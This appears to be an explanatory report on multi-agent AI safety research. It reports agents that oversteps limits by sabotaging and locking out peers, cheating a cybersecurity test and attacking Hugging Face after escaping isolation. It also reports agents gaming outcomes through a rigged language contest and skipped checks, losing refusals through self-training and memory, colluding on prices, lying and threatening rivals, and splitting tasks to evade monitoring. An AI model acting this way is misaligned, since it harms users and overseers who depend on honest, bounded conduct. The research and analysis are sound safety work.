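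A commenter on the post questioned whether safe AI requires a solution, because a system might become very capable while its learning algorithm stays fixed, and then it would never have to approve a new one. People still wrote the training algorithms of the self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026, which offers some support for this. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that such agents are likely.

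Language-model agents act without first proving that their actions are safe, so Löb's theorem won't stop them from building successors. But the theorem does rule out the simplest kind of proof that those successors are safe, so developers will have to rely on tests or weaker arguments.

### How small losses add up in delegation

In a collective, instructions can change even when no agent modifies itself. A lead agent tells a manager what a customer wants, and the manager tells a worker. If each handover keeps the instruction intact with probability *p*, then *n* handovers keep it intact with probability *pⁿ*.

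| Kept at each handover | After 10 handovers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving an instruction, the instruction is more likely than not to have changed after 69 handovers. For a 90% chance of surviving 100 handovers, each handover has to be about 99.9% reliable.

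Computers can copy text perfectly, so most of these losses will come from rewording and interpretation. Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest flight to Rome that doesn't leave at night, and an agent passes this on as "the cheapest flight to Rome". The next agent can complete the task without any sign that something is missing. If it had received only "a flight that doesn't leave at night", it would have had to ask for the destination. So a chain of agents may well keep the main goal but lose the limits on how to pursue it, and many safety instructions are limits of this kind.

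Whether an instruction survives delegation depends more on the number of handovers in a row than on the number of agents. In the earlier example of a tree of 1,111 agents, an instruction reaches each of the 1,000 workers in three steps. If each step is 99% reliable, the instruction arrives intact 97% of the time. On average, about 30 workers would receive a damaged version, though they might all be under the same manager.

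The formula also assumes that nobody corrects the errors. If each agent catches half of them by checking its understanding with the agent above it, 61% of instructions survive 100 handovers instead of 37%. Letting every agent read the customer's own words in a shared record works even better. Each agent then has a 1% chance of misreading them, however long the chain is. Self-improvement is harder to protect this way, because a new version inherits the changes made to earlier versions, and there may be no written statement of everything those versions did well.

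### What happened when agents changed themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents stay safe while they improve themselves through changes to their model weights, memory, tools and workflow. It calls self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended "misevolution".

Self-training that changes a model's weights can make it less safe. This happened to every model tested that had been trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a single model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. In a new 200-step training run, with safety measured every ten steps, the share of safe answers to harmful requests trended clearly downward. Nobody had trained these models on harmful material. An agent that had learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures also stopped refusing some harmful instructions, and it clicked on phishing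 sites that the original agent had avoided.

The effect of memory was even more striking because the weights stayed the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software faults for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without access to these summaries.

| | Before | With its memory |
|---|---|---|
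| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the request successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25% of cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Advice about fixing software nearly halved its refusals. What an agent reads evidently affects which goals it acts on, so its goals aren't held only in its weights.

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to showing a change of goal than the fall in refusals does. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them, and gave seven leading models a new request to handle in each case. A service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings would offer a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. A medical agent whose reassuring messages had received good feedback told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.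 Models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well in the past over what the user or the business needed in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so this figure doesn't measure how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, but the results were similar when they simulated conversations between agents and users.

Agents that built their own tools created and reused ones with possible security flaws in more than 76% of cases. When agents looked for tools on the internet, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

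Behaviour can also swing back and forth. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for finding symptoms in patients' records. From one version to the next, it could go from finding every case to finding none, and the swings were worst for rare symptoms. For brain fog, which affected 3% of patients, one version was 95% accurate but found no cases. Among 1,000 patients, it would miss all 30 with brain fog and wrongly flag about 20 others.

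The research group tried two remedies for the swings. A second agent that monitored and steered the process made them worse by overcorrecting. An agent that waited until the end and picked the best version worked well. Picking a version at the end seems a sound approach to goal drift too, but only if the selection test can detect the drift. For example, selecting by accuracy alone could have favoured the version that found nobody.

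Self-modification might make an agent harder to correct without changing how it usually behaves. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that learns from both task rewards and people's corrections. If it edits itself so that corrections have less and less effect, it can still do its job well and pass familiar tests. The problem appears only when people try to teach it something new. The case for this is theoretical apart from a small synthetic study, but developers could easily test for it by giving each version of an agent the same small set of corrections and measuring how far its behaviour changes.

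### The claim that isolated societies must become unsafe

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents can't keep improving itself, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at once. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

Their proof treats a model as a probability distribution over texts. A second distribution, π*, represents how a perfectly safe model would write. The distance of the agents' distribution P from this ideal is

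D = Σ π*(*z*) × log(π*(*z*) / P(*z*))

where the sum runs over all texts *z*. Suppose the ideal model gives a refusal 1% of the time and an ordinary answer otherwise. If the agents refuse 0.1% of the time, D is about 0.014. If they refuse only 0.01% of the time, D rises to about 0.036, although more than 99% of their output is the same kind as before.

Isolation means that the agents' next state depends only on their present state, with no new information about π*. In each round, the agents write *N* texts, perhaps filter them by their own standards, and train on the result. A kind of text that makes up a share *q* of their output will be missing from the sample with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. If the agents write 1,000 texts and refuse 0.1% of the time, there's a 37% chance that the sample contains no refusals, in which case that round doesn't train them to refuse. If their refusals fall to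 0.01%, the chance rises to 90%. A safe behaviour that has become rare can therefore disappear even though nobody trained against it.

This mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that safety always vanishes. It starts from a stage at which some safe behaviour is already too rare to appear reliably in the sample, and it doesn't prove that every system will reach that stage. It also assumes that a behaviour becomes less likely on average when the sample contains nothing similar to it. Real networks might violate this assumption, since training on honest answers to one kind of question could preserve honesty on others. Wang and colleagues also show that the agents' information about π* can't increase, but it could stay the same. A loss in one area might be offset by an improvement in another, so D need not rise.

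A simple remedy would be for the agents to keep a copy of the original model and compare themselves with it every few rounds. This wouldn't require new information from people, but it would break the assumption that agents learn only from their latest output. Wang and colleagues suggest such checks and a return to the last safe version, along with outside reviewers, outside data and the deletion of bad memories, but they didn't test any of these.

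In one experiment, two self-improving systems built on Qwen3-8B ran for 20 rounds. In the first, one agent set questions for another, and both updated their weights based on the results. In the second, agents talked to each other and stored summaries in memory. Both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests, on a test of 50, and both did worse on 817 questions about common misconceptions. The system that updated its weights lost more of its resistance to attacks, with its average harmfulness rising from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The system with memory lost more of its truthfulness, perhaps because its summaries passed on mistakes.

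These results agree with those of Shao and colleagues, but they only weakly support an impossibility theorem. A starting harmfulness score of 3.6 means the attacks already worked well. Both systems were isolated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of isolation from that of extra training. A third system that received outside corrections would have helped.

### How ideas spread between agents

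Errors in delegation arise separately in each worker, so two workers may misunderstand the same instruction in different ways. But when agents read each other's messages, many can pick up the same idea. On Moltbook, Wang and colleagues found that one agent had invented a religion called Crustafarianism, with its own scriptures and discussion section. Other agents announced that they had joined and wrote doctrine for it. Another agent proposed replacing English with 256 logical symbols to save tokens, and others began using the symbols and suggesting improvements.

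A post that urged AI systems to break free of human control won praise and offers of support, and agents added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that safety training wears away in long conversations between agents.

That may be right, but other explanations fit the same posts. An agent that writes scripture for a lobster religion may be joining in a game, and would stop if its owner gave it another task. Showing that its goals had changed would require testing it afterwards on something else. The examples are also a selection, with no count of how many agents ignored such posts or objected to them. In one case, an agent published what looked like a secret access key, and the replies included sensible advice to replace it at once. Wang and colleagues count this as collusion because the agents also joked about the leak, which seems a harsh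 reading. Moltbook also isn't an example of the process in their theorem, because reading a post changes an agent's context without training its weights.

Whether an idea takes over a population depends on how many others each convert persuades. If every agent that adopts an idea passes it on to two more, there are 1,024 new converts in the tenth round. If a filter stops 60% of transmissions, each agent persuades 0.8 others on average, and the idea dies out after reaching about five agents in all. An imperfect filter can therefore be enough, but it would have to stop more than 90% of transmissions if each agent could persuade ten others. The examples from Moltbook don't show whether the real number is closer to two or ten. Agents that write to a shared memory could also pass an idea on to later versions, which makes that memory a sensible place to put a filter.

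### Ideal agents and real ones

The coding agent kept the notes that were weakening its refusals, and the models that trained themselves didn't protect their goals either. These experiments count against Omohundro and Bostrom's expectation that agents will protect their goals, as a forecast about today's language-model agents.

The conditional version of the theory fits these results better. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent keeps its goals if it foresees what a change will do and judges the result by its present goals. The agents in these studies had no step for doing either. They saved a strategy because it had worked, much as the ignorant agent accepts a change whose effects it can't see. Losses like theirs are to be expected when these conditions aren't met, but the theory doesn't predict their size or that refusals will be among the first behaviours lost.

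It's less clear what will happen as agents become more capable. If Omohundro is right, agents with better foresight will protect their goals more. Shao and colleagues found no simple trend of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, was the most easily misled by its memory, and GPT-5 was the least. But those agents weren't told how their memories would affect them. A more direct test would show an agent its proposed notes, tell it that they will halve its refusals, and let it decide whether to keep them. If it declines, the agents had lacked foresight, which developers could supply by testing each change before the agent adopts it. If it accepts, better foresight won't be enough, because the agent isn't judging the change by the goals its developers thought they had given it.

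## How well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group

Testing every agent in a team does not always show that the team is safe, because a group can lack a property that all its members have. A property is compositional if a group is sure to have it whenever each of its members has it. Writing only in Spanish is compositional, because if every agent does it, all the team's messages are in Spanish. Keeping to a spending limit of $10 is not compositional, because a hundred agents that each keep to it can spend $1,000 between them.

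A group of agents can be misaligned even if each agent in it is aligned. Suppose a patient sees two doctors, and each doctor's agent writes a prescription. One agent chooses a blood thinner and the other a painkiller. Each agent does what its doctor intended, and each drug suits the complaint its agent was given. But neither agent can see the other's prescription, and the two drugs together can cause internal bleeding.

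One such case is enough to refute the claim that aligned agents always form an aligned group, but finding out how groups go wrong requires experiments. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that developers have to establish alignment afresh at each level, from the agent to the collective to the society around it. Großmann also admits that the experiments use different notions of alignment, and that none of them shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The experiments can still show whether agents that behave well alone continue to behave well together. Some groups fail although each step looks acceptable, as with the prescriptions. In others, agents do things that they would have no reason to do alone.

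### Divided work

Someone planning a crime can hide it from their helpers by giving each of them a harmless-looking job. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group of hackers used Claude to split a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. Its monitoring systems had failed to catch tasks divided up in this way.

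In that case the principal wanted the harm. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether dividing work makes agents behave worse even when nobody divides it for that purpose. The researchers gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to solve a client's business problem, based on a case in which a US federal agency had punished a company. The team members had roles such as research director or cost analyst and emailed each other. The single agent had to imagine a discussion between the same roles before writing its report.

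One client was a bank that wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and minority communities, who often extended their loans and paid late fees. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and suggested loans to help people build credit. A team running on the same model proposed finding areas where households earned less than $45,000, offering new loans to borrowers who were about to pay off their old ones, and keeping records to help defend the plan to regulators. Shen, Zhu and colleagues' shorter account, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, gives scores for this task from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

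Seven language models graded the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals get nearly full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

AI graders might favour a certain style of writing, so the researchers also had crowdworkers rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the single agents an average of 0.72 for ethics and the teams 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat larger gap. Only one person rated each proposal, so the check can't show how much people would disagree with each other, and none of the raters was an ethicist.

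The other two tasks were software projects with results that a computer could measure. One was a system that picks 50 news articles for readers. It had to attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5%, and the researchers had made false articles more popular on average. In one run, the single agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

while the team's code ranked them by

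0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

Suppose there are two articles, and the team's software is 0.9 confident in its assessment of each.

| | Popular false article | Less popular true article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected engagement | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation risk | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Single agent's ranking score | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Team's ranking score | 0.90 | 0.34 |

The single agent puts the true article first, while the team puts the false one first. In the actual run, misinformation made up 20% of the single agent's articles and 88% of the team's. The team also got 4.1 million views, compared with the single agent's 2.7 million. The agent that wrote the team's guide to the system stated that the goal was to minimise misinformation, but a different agent wrote the formula. That formula would make sense for a list of articles that moderators should check first, so the agent that wrote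 it may simply have misunderstood what the list was for.

Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the records. Agents with a narrow job, such as projecting the bank's income, tended to do it without considering what the whole plan would do to people. When other agents raised ethical concerns, the rest of the group often ignored their emails or stopped including them in the discussion.

A refusal therefore has much less effect in a team. If each agent has a 50% chance of refusing a harmful job, an agent working alone stops the job half the time. A team of ten that carries on without the members who refuse will stop only if all ten do, which happens about once in 1,000 jobs if they decide independently. The team could give every member a veto, as in Wentworth's pizza committee, but it would then block 40% of harmless jobs if each agent wrongly objected to 5% of them.

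Ordinary review didn't solve the problem. In the software teams, another agent had to approve each change. In one run, an agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it. The colleague it asked for approval had already written a more balanced ranking method, but approved the change without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers usually ran the existing tests and didn't compare the new code with their own. Consultancy agents often left a bad idea in the proposal and added a warning to it. Shen and colleagues suggest studying dedicated monitor agents, which they did not test.

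Across 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various roles and lines of communication, changing the structure made little difference. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more, and proposals became more ethical as that number fell. So the alignment of the members still matters a great deal, even though it doesn't guarantee that the team will be aligned.

The size of the gap also varied across the five models Shen and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was similar to Opus 4.1's. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap on a task about treating sepsis in intensive care nearly disappeared, but the gap on the news task hardly changed. The two GPT models showed no such gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly,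 so its teams worked poorly.

The tasks were also designed to make ethics and profit conflict. The researchers treated a single agent's behaviour as the standard for alignment, and their rubric for business value gave lower scores to proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. The results are good evidence that dividing work can weaken an agent's ethical restraint, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

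### Conflicting instructions

Agents can overwrite each other's work when they follow conflicting instructions. After seeing such a conflict in real use, Anthropic ran an experiment in which it told three copies of one model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. The program ran on a computer that all three could reach, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

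With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, locked each other out of the shared computer and disguised their programs so that nobody would remove them. Each agent had an ordinary instruction and, working alone, would have had no reason to sabotage anything.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: one agent won by force, shutting the others out; all but one agent gave up; all the agents accepted a truce; or the conflict was never settled. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile programs, left written apologies and asked a person to step in.

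The figure for Mythos 5 is encouraging, but it describes only the end of each run. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. More capable agents could also take forceful action faster. If the program had been a company's payment system, customers might have been unable to pay for an hour before the agents resolved the conflict.

Agents can also make a truce without consulting their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest between the languages and keep the version that performed best. An agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and gave up the work their users had asked for. John and David could trade away their vetoes over a pizza because the preferences were their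 own, whereas these agents traded away their users' instructions. The contest settled the conflict peacefully, but it was less aligned than stopping to ask a person which language they wanted.

People caused the original problem by giving incompatible orders. A shared record of who was working on the program would have revealed the conflict before any agent had work to defend. It wouldn't have settled which language to use, but the agents could have raised the question at the start.

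### Making the same choice at the same time

When Anthropic started 30 agents on building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Thirty human programmers would probably have chosen many different names. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

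Agents that behave identically can cause harm when they compete for something scarce. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number. Asking more often is a sensible tactic if other agents ask rarely. But the agents had no other way to coordinate, and they all used this tactic, with programs that asked 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents could agree on rules might help, depending on their instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

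Similar agents can also easily cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which each bought for a wholesale price of 10. Customers in this kind of game buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards 10. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

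They also colluded without the channel, by reading the public price list and matching each other's prices to the penny. Suppose four sellers charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, so each makes a profit of 25 × 5 = 125 per round. If one cuts its price to 14, it gets all the customers and makes 100 × 4 = 400 that round. The others then match the cut, and each makes 25 × 4 = 100 per round from then on. The first seller gained 275 but now makes 25 less per round than before the cut, so its gain is gone after 11 more rounds. In a long game, a seller that expects rivals to match every cut has a good reason to keep its price high, even without an agreement.

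Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, since fierce competition would also bring every seller to nearly the same price. Collusion keeps that price further above the wholesale price. If prices stay high, each agent is serving its own principal well, but customers pay more. Forbidding collusion may not prevent this. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which instructions not to collude could fail when agents were under pressure to make profits, while rules that software enforced during the game reduced harmful coordination.

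### Why ten reviewers can be no better than one

A correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, instructions or an environment. Such failures weaken one of the most common safety measures, which is to have several agents check a piece of work.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a fault 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are identical and always make the same mistakes, all three miss it 10% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing.

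Most real cases lie in between. The table assumes that each reviewer still misses 10% of faults, that some of these are invisible to everyone in the group, and that the reviewers miss the rest independently.

| Share of each reviewer's misses that the whole group has in common | Faults that three reviewers all miss | Faults that ten reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| One tenth | 1.1% | 1.0% |
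| Half | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even a small overlap in what reviewers miss removes most of the benefit of using several. If three reviewers share a tenth of their misses, they let through about ten times as many faults as three independent reviewers would, and adding seven more like them hardly helps. Adding one reviewer that can catch what the others miss would help more.

Gradient Institute (2026) makes the same point about agents that confirm each other's information. If they are in effect one agent under several names, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. Different families may still share blind spots, for example if they learned from the same web pages. A developer can measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many no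 reviewer catches.

### Following the majority

Agents can also become more alike by copying each other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of agents that each supported one of two opinions. At each step, they picked one agent at random, told it what all the others thought and asked for its opinion. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, and for almost all of them the probability that an agent would choose opinion A closely followed

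P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. The number *h* is the agent's own leaning towards A, β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

The table shows what happens when β is 2 and an agent leans weakly (*h* = 0.2) or strongly (*h* = 0.4) towards A.

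| Agents now supporting A | Chance of choosing A, weak leaning | Chance of choosing A, strong leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 25% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 8% | 17% |

Support for A grows if an agent's chance of choosing A is higher than the share of agents who already support it. From an even split, both the group with the weak leaning and the group with the strong leaning move towards A. But if only 10% support A at the start, agents with the weak leaning choose it 8% of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. Agents with the strong leaning choose A 17% of the time, so support for A grows.

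De Marzo and colleagues used this formula to predict which groups could get stuck, then tested the predictions by starting groups with 95% of the agents holding the opinion they leaned against. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered. It predicted that groups could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

Agents that join a group temporarily can change its view permanently. In a discussion of a question about gender, 35 agents that never changed their minds joined a group of 50 running on Gemma 3 27B. The group adopted their view and kept it after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents couldn't permanently change the view of a group running on the same model. So a strong enough leaning protects a group from lasting change, and a developer could test for it topic by topic.

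In this study, an agent counts as aligned if it follows its own default opinion, whether or not the developers wanted it to have that opinion. The agents saw how many others held each view, but not their reasons. A group that could discuss the question might recover more easily, or it might find more reasons to agree with the majority.

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) assigned each agent a side of an issue and then let the agents discuss it. In all five models tested without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. With discussion, GPT-4.1 agents stayed in separate camps, Claude Sonnet 5 agents partly did, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents abandoned their camps. The change therefore came from the discussion. Whether abandoning a side is a fault depends on the agent's job. People want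 a juror to respond to good arguments, but someone who hires an agent to argue their side of a dispute doesn't want the other side to win it over.

Procedural details can matter as much as the arguments. Großmann describes an experiment in which changing the order of the agents substantially changed the group's decisions, although the models and prompts stayed the same. A developer can test how firm a decision is by reversing the order. If the decision also reverses, it probably depends more on who spoke first than on the evidence.

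### Trusting too much and too little

Groups have an advantage when their members know different things, but only if each member can judge which reports to believe. Anthropic tested whether agents can detect a liar. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing between two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody had told the agent that a scout might lie. When the rate of lying was set higher, agents running on Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

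The opposite mistake is to ignore a true report. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Omar and Ruth. All four know the same two facts in favour of Omar, and each also knows one fact in favour of Ruth that the others don't. Together they have four facts for Ruth and two for Omar, but each starts with two for Omar and one for Ruth. Unless they share what they know, they will all vote for Omar.

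In the hiring test described earlier, groups running on most models did worse than a coin toss. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people often keep quiet about a fact that only they know, or mention it once and drop it when the others seem to agree with each other.

Making agents more suspicious would help protect the group from liars, but it would also make the group more likely to dismiss an honest member who knows something the others don't. Suppose a group hears 100 objections, each from a lone member who contradicts everyone else. Fifty come from liars and fifty from honest members with information the others lack. The group will be right 50 times whether it believes all of the objections or none of them. It can do better only by distinguishing between the objectors, for example by checking whether their earlier reports turned out to be true.

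Human institutions help people do this. Anthropic's examples are courts, which give less weight to witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and reputation, which discourages lying. Most agents have no reputation to lose, and a new copy of an agent won't remember who lied to the previous one. A shared record of past reports and how they turned out could partly make up for this, as long as the liars can't edit it.

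Training an agent to resist manipulation can make it treat others worse. Anderson describes a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training for business tasks and partly to training against hostile agents. When Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

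### Reliable groups from unreliable members

A group can also behave better than its members. Banks often require one person to request a large payment and another to approve it, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice to steal. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies this idea to a system in which the agents that check the work have access to different information from the agents that write it. The software enforces this restriction, so it doesn't depend on the agents following instructions.

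They then asked the system to write a review of research from raw search records, which it couldn't do properly. It first tried to invent the missing material. Over five rounds of checking, it moved towards refusing the task and suggesting alternatives, without being told to. One task is weak evidence, but the result is the opposite of what happened in the consultancies, where refusals disappeared as the work went on.

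Both systems divided information among agents, but only one required the work to pass a check, which may explain why their results differed. In the consultancy, an objector could only send an email, which its colleagues were free to ignore. In *Artificial Organisations*, the work had to pass a separate checking stage. A checker also needs to know the goal of the whole task, since the reviewer who approved the misinformation strategy had the power to reject it.

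Pierucci and colleagues point out that developers choose the rules by which agents interact, including what each agent can see and remember, and which agent acts first. They can therefore change one rule at a time and see whether a harmful pattern disappears. For example, developers can routinely erase agents' memories of the previous day to test whether memory causes a panic, which would be hard to do in a human society.

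### Do newer models solve the problem?

Several of these failures are becoming rarer. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap on most of Shen and colleagues' tasks. Mythos 5 reached truces where older models fought, was harder to fool with false reports, and was the only model whose groups usually found the better option in the hiring test. In the game-building experiment, Sonnet 5 shared code among 80 agents much better than its predecessor.

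Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents. Its own results support a weaker claim, since its newer models did better on most of the tests. But the improvement is uneven. In the discussions that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1 held its assigned positions more firmly than the newer models did. On the news task, Opus 4.5 teams recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1 teams, but single agents improved by about the same amount, so the gap between teams and single agents remained.

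It's also unclear how much of the progress came from greater ability. Shen and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.5 had extra alignment training, because Anthropic had tested it specifically for safety in agent tasks, especially those involving email. If they are right, developers can reduce these failures by working on them directly, but a new model may not improve in areas they haven't tested.

### Are laboratory groups too uniform?

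Most of these experiments used groups of copies of one model with similar instructions. Agents in the real world will have different makers, owners and histories, and Anthropic expects them to behave in more varied ways than its test groups did. The experiments may therefore be a poor guide to real groups, especially for failures that come from similarity. Thirty agents from ten companies would probably not give their work the same name, and might not all flood a queue with requests at the same moment.

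Variety helps much less with the other problems. The two doctors' agents could come from different companies and still prescribe drugs that are dangerous together. Conflicting instructions might even become more common, because agents with different principals have more to disagree about.

Real groups may also be less varied than they look. A company that finds a good agent can run a thousand copies of it, and thousands of companies may use the same popular model under different names. Anderson adds that quite different agents can read the same website or work on the same code, so a single misleading page could cause many of them to fail at once. A company could roughly estimate its own risk by giving a hundred of its agents the same unusual decision, without letting them talk to each other, and counting the different answers.

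## A case from July 2026: isolated test agents that formed an organisation

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could talk to each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed an organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent works on its own task. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as part of a joint effort to cheat on the test.

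METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the group worked. METR, which evaluates AI systems, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From a request for help to joint projects

The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first agent didn't realise it had started this and thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. That was partly true, since other agents had set up a less popular board five hours earlier without its knowledge.

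Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. As agents learned more, they increasingly posted information and ideas. Of the messages METR could classify, about 37,000 were of this kind, and only about 3,800 were explicit coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks then joined larger projects, since a general way to pass the test would have helped them all.

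### A founder, a successor and other coordinators

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer called the founder its predecessor and skipped a check that was recorded as done in the founder's notes. The founder kept running alongside the newcomer for a while.

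The successor saw that agents were duplicating each other's work and decided to delegate instead of trying to "own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, falling from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 48%.

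The successor therefore had much more influence than its own messages would suggest, but it didn't run everything. Most assignments came from other agents, and any agent could read the board and choose a project. In a strict tree, every assignment would descend from the agent at the top. The group combined command with a shared record and made little use of exchange, though METR found a few trades, such as one in which two agents each agreed to run a process for the other.

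When the agents investigated why their computers sometimes restarted without warning, the board helped them correct a bad theory, but putting one agent in charge didn't help much. The investigation began when one agent asked whether others had seen the restarts. Several blamed a lack of memory, until others reported restarts when plenty was free. Another agent thought it had found a pattern and predicted the next restart, but it was wrong and others soon corrected it. The successor then made one agent responsible for the question, but that agent made little progress. Eventually a different agent built a system that logged restarts automatically.

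New coordinators took over during the attack and divided agents into "lanes", each with its own job. METR identified eleven main coordinators, all of which had stopped running by early on 12 July. Activity then fell sharply, but many ordinary members stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the group depended on its coordinators or whether new ones would have replaced them.

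### Ownership, holds and vetoes

Agents that share files can undo each other's work, like the two sales agents that overwrote a shop's stock count. The group developed rules to prevent this. Each owner was responsible for a file or project. Agents used holds to ask others to wait and vetoes to tell an agent not to go ahead.

One team had a file that only its owner was allowed to change. The file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate with a copy weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and agreed to hold its own changes.

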